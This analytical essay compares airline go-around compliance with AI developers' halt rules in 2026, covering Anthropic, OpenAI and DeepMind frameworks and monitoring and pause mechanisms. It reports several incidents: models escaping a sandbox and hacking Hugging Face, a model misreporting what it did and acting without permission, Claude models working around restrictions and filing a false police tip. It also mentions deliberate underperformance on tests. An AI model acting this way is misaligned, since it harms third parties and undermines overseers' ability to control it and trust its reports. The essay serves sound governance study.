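A required call at 500 feet on every flight would have made the first officer's silence at Burbank noticeable, but it would have added little at Mangalore because the first officer there did speak up.

A call is also unreliable when the caller misjudges the approach. In the NASA and FAA simulator experiment, most pilots who landed from outside the limits wrongly believed they had met them, so they would presumably have called "stable" in good faith. A pilot who calls "stable" 500 times a year may also stop checking first.

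Briefing the go-around beforehand is meant to leave crews less to think about at the last minute. Crews usually brief the approach half an hour or more before landing, so Blajev and Curtis suggest a short reminder just before the approach begins, covering the weather threats and what would make the crew go around. They also want crews to hear the accident and compliance statistics every couple of months. No airline has published a test of briefings on their own.

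### A go-around on either pilot's call

In 2007, an Embraer 170 was landing in snow with the first officer flying. At 80 feet the captain could not see the end of the runway and said, "let's go", meaning go around. The first officer replied that he could see it, landed, and ran off the end of the runway. EASA's *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010) reprints the FAA safety alert that followed. The airline hadn't stated in its training guidance that either pilot could call for a go-around, and its pilots interpreted a monitoring captain's call in different ways.

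The FAA recommended that airlines let either pilot call for a go-around and require the pilot flying to begin it immediately. In its alert, the FAA reasoned that crews can settle many matters by discussion but don't have time to discuss this one. In effect, each pilot can veto the landing. An unnecessary veto leads to one extra go-around, which is usually a small burden.

The alert came out on 1 March 2010, less than three months before the Mangalore accident. Under such a rule, the first officer's "Go around, Captain" would have been an instruction, and he would have had clearer grounds to take the controls when the captain ignored it. In 2011 the FAA told its inspectors to check whether US airlines had adopted the policy, but no one has published a measurement of its effect on compliance.

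### Practice from unprepared positions

Pilots practise go-arounds in every simulator session, but usually with one engine out and plenty of warning, according to *Unexpected Go-Arounds*. Go-arounds that surprise the crew, often earlier in the approach, are more likely to cause problems. The Civil Aviation Authority therefore wants crews to practise with all engines running, from high and low energy, close to the ground and with various flap and gear settings. The FAA's *Scenario-Based Go-Around Training* encouraged similar training after a study of loss-of-control events, four of which happened during go-arounds. In *A Training Study to Improve Monitoring During A Go-Around*, NASA researchers tried to train the monitoring pilot for the manoeuvre.

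This training should make go-arounds safer, which matters more if crews start flying more of them. It probably wouldn't persuade crews to go around, since the pilots in the 2012 survey who landed were already confident about the manoeuvre. The survey measured general confidence, though, and a pilot may feel less sure at 150 feet with the engines at idle.

### Automatic alerts

Software can monitor the approach without getting tired or deferring to the captain. Honeywell's SmartLanding runs on the aircraft's ground proximity warning system and checks the approach angle, speed and flap setting. According to FlightGlobal, between 1,000 and 450 feet it announces the fault, for example "too high, too high", and displays the words. If the approach is still outside the limits at 450 feet, it announces "unstable, unstable". (Blajev and Curtis put the first alert at 450 feet and the last at 300.)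 If the aircraft then floats too far, about a third of the way along the runway according to AIN (2025), the system gives a long-landing alert.

Airbus's system, ROPS, uses the aircraft's actual energy to calculate whether it can stop on the available runway. Blajev and Curtis write that if it can't, a "runway too short" warning appears at 400 feet and a spoken alert follows at 200.

The two systems can respond differently to the same approach. A jet approaching a dry 12,000-foot runway 25 knots too fast might set off SmartLanding but not ROPS, because it has ample room to stop. A stable approach to a short, slippery runway might set off ROPS but not SmartLanding. ROPS warns later but about a more specific danger, so pilots may find its warnings harder to dismiss as overcautious.

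Blajev and Curtis think, though they have not measured it, that such systems could be the single most effective way to improve go-around decisions. Honeywell (2025) announced that Southwest, the airline in the Burbank accident, had chosen SmartLanding for its 737s, but gave no figures for its effect on go-arounds. Independent before-and-after data for either system do not seem to be public.

The Burbank captain landed despite repeated automatic warnings, and busy pilots in Dehais's experiment missed alarms, which gives some reason for caution about relying on automatic alerts. SmartLanding's alerts start earlier, when pilots may still have attention to spare, and they name the fault. An airline would still have to make a go-around compulsory after the final alert and check the recordings to see whether crews obeyed.

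### Penalties for hard landings

Some measures lead pilots to make a different mistake. A senior commander at the airline in the Mangalore accident later said that its counselling over hard landings had led the captain and many of his colleagues to hold the aircraft just above the runway for longer to get a softer touchdown. This floating uses up runway. The Mangalore landing was long mainly because the aircraft was far too high and fast, so the counselling was at most a contributing cause. But a penalty that encourages floating creates more landings that call for a go-around, without making crews more willing to fly one.

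Ten days after the crash, India's aviation regulator issued a circular telling operators to follow their approach and landing procedures strictly, according to a minister's answer in parliament (Lok Sabha, *Correct Landing Procedures*, 2010). Ten years later, the same airline had an accident at Kozhikode after its pilots continued another unstable approach. One accident can't show that the circular had no effect, but it suggests that restating a rule is a weak remedy.

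India still responds firmly to hard landings. The Week (2024) reported that Air India had taken a pilot off duty during an inquiry into a hard landing in Dubai. The regulator requires extra training for the pilots involved, including simulator sessions. Business Standard reports that the regulator challenged Akasa Air for giving a captain only counselling after a hard landing. On that flight, the aircraft reportedly bounced and the pilot then selected go-around power. Going around would not have exempted the pilot from the training, because the rule applies to the earlier touchdown.

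Pilots in India can also be punished for landing too far along the runway. Frontline reports that after an aircraft overran the runway at Jabalpur, the regulator faulted the captain for continuing despite a long float and suspended both pilots for a year. A pilot floating above a runway in India therefore risks retraining for a hard landing and suspension for a long one. Only a go-around avoids both risks, which in principle makes it more attractive, but no published data show whether Indian crews go around more often as a result. An airline that penalizes hard landings can check its flight recordings for signs of floating. If touchdowns become softer and also move further along the runway, its pilots are probably floating to avoid the penalty.

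## What halt rules do AI developers have, and have they been used?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have written rules that can stop the release of an AI model and, in some cases, its training. Most of these rules leave the decision to senior executives, and Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work in 2026, apparently more because their people judged it necessary than because a published threshold required it. Public records do not show how often a model meets a trigger, so outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate like the one for go-arounds.

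### Three frameworks

The companies wrote these rules themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

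All three set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to very serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors' progress or safeguards | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model reaches a "critical capability level" in an area such as cyberattacks or AI research |
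| Is the halt mandatory? | In two scenarios only | On paper, yes: no release at High without sufficient safeguards, and no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | For release, yes, until a governance body accepts the safety case; the duty to stop training is much less firm |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Corporate governance bodies |
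| Protection | No retaliation against staff who report breaches of the policy | Staff can report breaches under a separate policy | Nothing specific in the framework |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.)

Anthropic commits to delay in only two scenarios, so crossing a threshold does not by itself require it to stop. In the first, it has developed, or will very soon develop, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

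Suppose Anthropic is about to finish such a model and two rivals are three months behind, one with good safeguards and the other with poor ones. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and one rival is unsafe. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it would not have to pause. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies.

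The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Presumably either executive can block a plan by withholding approval, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree.

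Anthropic's protection is the most detailed of the three. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. But the protection is for people who report noncompliance, so it may not cover a researcher who argues for a pause that the policy leaves optional.

### Promises that the companies weakened

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all three of these developers, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

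Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Its first policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

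Anthropic removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy calls this a collective action problem, because if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

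This is a serious argument, but under it the commitment lapses when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to carry on. The AI blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The rewritten policy did add some accountability, including regular public risk reports and outside review of some of them.

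Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic dropped its promise as its models were approaching the threshold, though the timing doesn't show that it changed the policy for that reason.

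OpenAI loosened its rules earlier, in April 2025. It had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take other precautions. From 2025 it said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made at least part of their safety rules conditional on what their rivals do.

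### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publishing and reporting duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law sets a capability threshold at which a developer must stop.

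The California law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so it could give the company's own halt rule legal force. But Anthropic and OpenAI both meet their legal requirements with documents separate from their voluntary policies, so a halt clause in a voluntary policy doesn't automatically become a legal duty.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from 18 August, describes several halts that followed:

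- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave no date for starting it.

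The TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a pause in frontier training. That description is fair, but the pause did not cover all frontier training. OpenAI continued smaller runs and some work on Astra, its next flagship model.

The post does not name anyone who ordered these halts or cite a clause that required them. OpenAI wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its safety standards, which sounds like a decision by its leaders. It gave two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. The break-in alone seems to have prompted the first halt, since OpenAI did not reach its judgment about Astra until 7 August.

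That judgment is the closest publicly known case to a developer continuing work on a model that had met a mandatory trigger. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. After 7 August, a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused, but some training and testing went ahead under OpenAI's strictest security controls.

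OpenAI could argue that it had found only that Astra "may" be Critical, and that it had begun to specify and apply stronger safeguards. Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI itself judged both the threshold and the safeguards. If a company can continue whenever the evidence is merely suggestive, its halt rule is weaker than it looks.

### A 30-minute rule

The August post also set out a new rule that is much closer to a pre-authorized halt. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above a certain level of ability, and it works in steps:

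1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

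In the fourth step, the teams need proof to continue but can stop without it, and the post includes no requirement that they ask an executive first. However, OpenAI only "expects" the pause rather than strictly requiring it, doesn't say who decides if the teams disagree, and doesn't promise in the post to protect anyone who stops an expensive run over a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, so the rule takes extra computing power even when nothing goes wrong.

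OpenAI has since made stopping faster. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which the company announced on 9 November. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically.

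Under the August rule, noticing a problem and deciding what to do could take an hour. The stop itself would take about 1 percent of that time, so a faster response would have to come mostly from noticing and deciding faster. The automatic stop skips the decision, but only for one easily recognized condition. OpenAI has not published how often either rule has led to a pause.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch had been days or weeks away, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue with tasks without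 asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had narrowly missed its safety standard. The company does not seem to have published that standard as a numerical limit before the decision, and the three capability areas in the 2025 framework do not include deception or acting without permission. So the test results caused the halt, but probably not by meeting a published condition for one.

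Reports have not established whether Jain, the chief executive or a committee made the final decision, or how long OpenAI took to make it after seeing the results. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) also reports, and Jain explained the decision to the press.

Accounts also conflicted over who was responsible for such assessments. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

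OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. The case shows that a developer will cancel a release at a late stage, when doing so is embarrassing and presumably expensive. It is weaker evidence that developers would accept longer halts, because OpenAI could expect to have another model ready fairly soon. OpenAI also stopped only a release, not development. It said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

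On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would reverse the usual default, since a run would stop unless someone justified continuing it. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a written framework for the practice.

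### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Neither of the policy's two commitments to delay covers an event like this, so the suspension appears to have been a management decision. Anthropic did not publicly name the person or committee that made it. The halt was broad but less disruptive than a pause in training would have been, because researchers can run many tests on simulated websites.

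Discovering the problem was the slow part. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, and police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. A strict halt rule and a quick decision would not have helped during those two months.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy treats automated AI research as a danger because it could make all other capabilities, including dangerous ones, develop very quickly. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a major cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

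For example, suppose more computing power and better algorithms normally improve training ninefold in a year. If progress were twice as fast, one year would bring two years' gains, which is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about the trend.

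The policy then called for the following:

- ambitious security research projects
- logs of all critical AI development work, with AI checking them for threats from people and from AI systems
- systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended
- internal testers who find more ways around the safeguards than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them
- public risk reports on all of this, with outside review

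None of these is a halt. The policy also describes the safety arguments that every developer should be able to make at this point, including that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic recommends this standard to the industry but does not commit to meeting it alone. Anthropic would have had to delay only if one of the two scenarios that depend on competitors applied, and it has not said publicly that either does.

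There is no public sign that the determination led Anthropic to delay any training or release. The company said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out the sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Continuing work after meeting its threshold does not appear to have broken the company's policy, because the 2026 version no longer required a general pause.

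Under the old policy, the same finding would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models, and to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. We don't know whether it would have had to pause.

Anthropic may also have crossed the threshold months before it said so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned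 towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold at that point.

If the reading METR favours less is right, Anthropic took almost four months to recognize the trigger. The allowance for expected progress is meant to prevent such delays, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. It may have worked in November, when Anthropic did not wait for current models to meet the definition. But readers can't check the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

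Anthropic had also changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date METR examined. Under the revised wording, steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to mark when AI starts rapidly improving itself, which had proved hard to define. The reason is sensible, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and decided when it applied.

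In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing AI development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that it will not slow down alone and that AI that improves itself is the core of its business plan. On that reading, the company is promising investors the same progress that triggers its safety threshold.

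### Why there is no compliance rate

We can't calculate a compliance rate because developers don't publish how many times a model met a trigger that required a halt, or how many times they stopped. They announce some halts, but they don't disclose every warning, internal debate or decision to continue.

Counting the known cases would be misleading because most of the halts described here had no clear published trigger, while the clearest trigger, Anthropic's in November, didn't require a halt. OpenAI's judgment about Astra is an intermediate case, in which the rule was mandatory but the finding was uncertain and the stop was partial. Developers are also more likely to publicize a cautious decision than a warning they overrode, so even a long list of halts would not show that they usually stop when their rules require it.

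There is a little evidence on compliance with lesser rules. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported several lapses. It finished one set of model tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well have been right, but compliance before and after the change can't be compared directly.

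Better data probably exist inside the companies. Anthropic's policy commits it to updating its board quarterly on reports of noncompliance, and to having an outside party review roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures. But that review doesn't cover outcomes, so the reviewer could find full compliance in a year when Anthropic crossed a threshold and carried on.

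## What do the airlines' results imply for AI developers?

The airlines' experience suggests that a halt rule and a promise not to punish people for halting are often not enough to make them halt. An AI developer would probably also need triggers that its staff can measure and trust, someone outside the project to announce when a trigger is met, practice at halting, and a record of every decision to continue. Nobody seems to have tested this combination at an AI developer, so these are inferences from aviation. The 3 percent compliance rate for unstable approaches isn't an estimate of how often developers will obey their own halt rules.

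### Published comparisons

Writers on AI safety have borrowed ideas from cockpits, car factories, reactors and spacecraft, but apparently not from the research on go-around compliance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains one of the most detailed proposals. It describes a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could stop a training run at once through a single person on duty. The project would keep that person away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the stop might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

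Hastings-Woodhouse cites three precedents: cockpit training that teaches junior pilots to speak up, the andon cable that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line, and stop-work authority, which lets employees on hazardous sites refuse unsafe work. Stop-work authority is an imperfect precedent because US court rulings protect a worker who refuses a dangerous task but don't let that worker halt a whole project. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves its use in AI to further research.

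*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty older ways of stopping or checking a decision. For example, any station can hold a rocket launch countdown by calling "no-go", without having to win an argument first. The paper recommends that AI companies name the person who can stop a system and publish whether anyone has used or tested that power. It also concedes that institutions built these mechanisms for slower technologies, within one country's borders, and mostly for harm that people could undo. An AI system may also read a check and plan around it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies take their advice.

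In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to AI companies. They also draw on the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They acknowledge that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and that engineers can inspect a rubber seal more easily than a model. The public evidence of drift also fits companies that are learning. The researchers propose distinguishing the two by whether a company revises its safety policy in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosens it in response to competitors, which would suggest drift. Anthropic cited competition as one reason for dropping its general pause commitment. This is some evidence of drift, but one revision doesn't establish a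 pattern.

Other writers doubt that the usual comparisons fit. High-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear plants, do dangerous work with very few accidents. Hollander, who worked for many years in chip and autonomous-vehicle design, thinks those two industries are a better parallel for AI. An early survey of high-reliability organizations, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, found no strong lesson for AI. *We Know What It Looks Like*, from If Anyone Builds It, contrasts AI companies with air traffic control and argues that even the most cautious developer could not build superhuman AI safely with current methods. If that is right, a reliable halt rule would help only if the halt lasted until the methods changed.

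### The cockpit and the committee

| | Go-around | AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | Hours to weeks |
| Who decides | Two pilots | Executives, committees or several teams |
| Direct cost | Minutes and some fuel | Days or weeks of delay |
| Danger in stopping | The crew may lose control of the aircraft | Little direct danger, but a less careful rival may get ahead |
| Cases to learn from | About 1.5 million landings from unstable approaches a year | A handful of public halts |
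| What happens next | The crew usually tries again | Someone must decide what evidence is enough to restart |

As the fourth row shows, developers have a weaker safety excuse for continuing than pilots do. A pilot can reasonably argue that going around is sometimes more dangerous than landing. Pausing a training run puts nobody in immediate danger, so a developer has to justify continuing by what competitors would do, which is much harder to check.

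Competition could easily make compliance worse than in aviation. A developer that pauses may lose customers and researchers to rivals, whereas an airline keeps its passengers when a crew goes around. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Far more money is also at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Airlines lose little to rivals when their crews go around, but Blajev and Curtis still thought cultural change would be much easier if the industry moved together.

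A long decision also gives people time to find reasons to continue. A captain at 500 feet can't change the criteria for a stable approach, but a company's executives can revise a threshold, commission another test or decide that the evidence is only suggestive.

On the other hand, AI developers have more time to decide than pilots do, which removes some of the reasons pilots continue an unstable approach. Pilots can miss a warning while they are setting the flaps, but a committee that meets for two days has time to notice it. The committee can also ask for a second opinion, and it may find a flagrant breach hard to hide because many employees will know about its decision. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* points to NASA, which stopped the Apollo programme for twenty months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, despite its race with the Soviet Union. OpenAI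 also paused some training for two weeks in 2026, and wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

But these halts followed a fatal fire and a break-in that had already done damage. A halt based on a warning alone, before any harm, is a better comparison for a go-around rule. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had a warning and time to argue about it in a teleconference the night before, but their managers overruled them.

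Outsiders may also know less about developers' pauses than they think. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The same article quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wants predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

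There are too few cases to be sure, but developers seem more likely to halt after visible harm than after a test result that only insiders know.

The 3 percent figure can't settle the question either. It covers a vast number of approaches, most of them low-risk, under rules that usually required a go-around. AI triggers are rare and meant for severe danger, and many don't require a halt at all. Even within aviation, compliance varies widely between airlines and is higher for the worst approaches. AI developers can still draw a more modest lesson from the airlines, that an organization can break a clear rule nearly every time for years without knowing it.

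### A promise of no blame is not enough

Only about 4 percent of surveyed pilots thought their company reprimands pilots for going around, yet crews land from about 97 percent of unstable approaches. AI developers make similar no-fault promises. Anthropic, for example, bans retaliation against staff who report breaches. If these promises have the same result, employees will feel free to object but the work will continue anyway.

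That is roughly what happened in the three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied. People raised concerns and managers overruled them, all through the proper procedures. A promise of no blame might have protected the objectors without changing the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore prefers a process that must resolve a dispute to one that only passes it on. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection, and the employee can appeal. Ideally, the panel includes members from outside the employee's chain of command.

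However, AI staff may have more to fear than pilots do. Crews fly more than 100,000 go-arounds a year, so one more hardly stands out. A researcher who stops a large training run could delay hundreds of colleagues and, if the company is about to list on the stock market, cost them money. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that US government employees have often avoided dissent channels for fear of retaliation, although most agencies forbid it. For some developers, fear may be the first problem to fix, even if other changes are also needed.

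### Triggers that staff can measure and believe

A pilot can check the airspeed against a numerical limit. Even so, many pilots doubt the limits, and in the NASA and FAA simulator trial, most of those who landed outside the limits thought they had met them. Triggers for halting AI work tend to be vaguer. No instrument shows whether a model could replace all of a company's researchers, and METR could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed that threshold by July 2026, even with access to private data.

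The required response is often vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would pause development if their safeguards fell short. The best four got 50 percent, and the other eight got 25 percent or less.

Some triggers don't require anyone to measure danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer list in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step. If the list includes a security test of the current model, the next training run can't start until that test is finished. Similarly, under the stabilized approach criteria, an approach is unstable if the crew hasn't completed its checklists by the gate, even if the speed is perfect. Staff can hardly dispute whether a test is finished, though they can still question its quality.

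Staff also have to think the trigger is sensible. Commenters on the 2023 blog post *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* describe biology laboratories where workers ignore rules they consider excessive, such as washing their hands for 15 minutes. One suggests separating the rules that matter from those that exist to protect the institution. But another reports, second-hand, that highly trained people in a high-security virus laboratory put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits. They knew the danger, and the commenter thinks they relaxed because nothing bad had happened. Belief in a rule may therefore fade unless someone maintains it.

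A developer could measure that belief with a survey like the 2012 one of pilots, describing a series of test results to its researchers and asking at which one they would stop. If most would continue well past the official trigger, the company would know before a real case arose that it had to either change the trigger or persuade the researchers to stop there.

The main danger of a precise trigger is that people will try to avoid setting it off, which they can do by choosing an easier test or by stopping testing just short of the limit. A model may also perform badly on purpose, a problem pilots don't have with airspeed indicators. And a precise trigger covers only the dangers that developers foresaw. OpenAI's first halt in the summer of 2026 followed a break-in, not a test score. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends that developers also have a way to act when no threshold has been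 met. A short list of compulsory triggers plus a general power to stop would cover both foreseen and unforeseen dangers, but only compliance with the list would be easy to measure.

### A caller from outside the project

Airlines have the pilot who isn't flying call out deviations. Pilots also reported prompts much more often when describing go-arounds than when describing landings, though this is weak evidence that prompts cause go-arounds.

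The leader of an AI project resembles the pilot flying, with months of work behind a planned release and probably a deadline, so it makes sense for someone else to announce that a model has met a trigger. OpenAI's automated monitoring now does some of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose going further, by appointing an outside supervisor who can stop certain actions and doesn't report to the chief executive. They cite NASA's rule that a separate team, with its own managers and budget, must check software that could kill astronauts.

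An outside supervisor is more independent but knows less. The pilot monitoring sits beside the pilot flying and reads the same instruments, whereas an outside supervisor depends on the developer for access and often for the expertise to interpret what it finds. Calling for a halt may also change nothing if the caller has no power to impose one. At Mangalore, the first officer called for a go-around three times, but the captain continued the approach.

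Giving everyone that power also means that an employee could use it by mistake or for sabotage. Suppose 1,000 people can each stop a project's main run, and each does so wrongly once in ten years. The project would have 100 false stops a year. If each stop lasts an hour, the project loses a little over 1 percent of its time, but if each takes a day to recover from, it loses more than a quarter. Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for stops longer than an hour, which is a sensible compromise if engineers can restart a run quickly.

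### Rehearsing a halt

Pilots get little practice at unexpected go-arounds, and AI developers have even less experience of halting. The command that stops a single training run is simple, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, but getting permission to use it could take much longer.

The US government practises something similar with CRITIC, its system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. Before CRITIC, such a message took nine and a half hours to reach the White House. That fell to less than an hour in the system's first year, and exercises now aim for under ten minutes. The early gain came from the new system rather than from drills, but the figures show that an organization can measure and shorten the time a warning takes to reach the person who must act on it.

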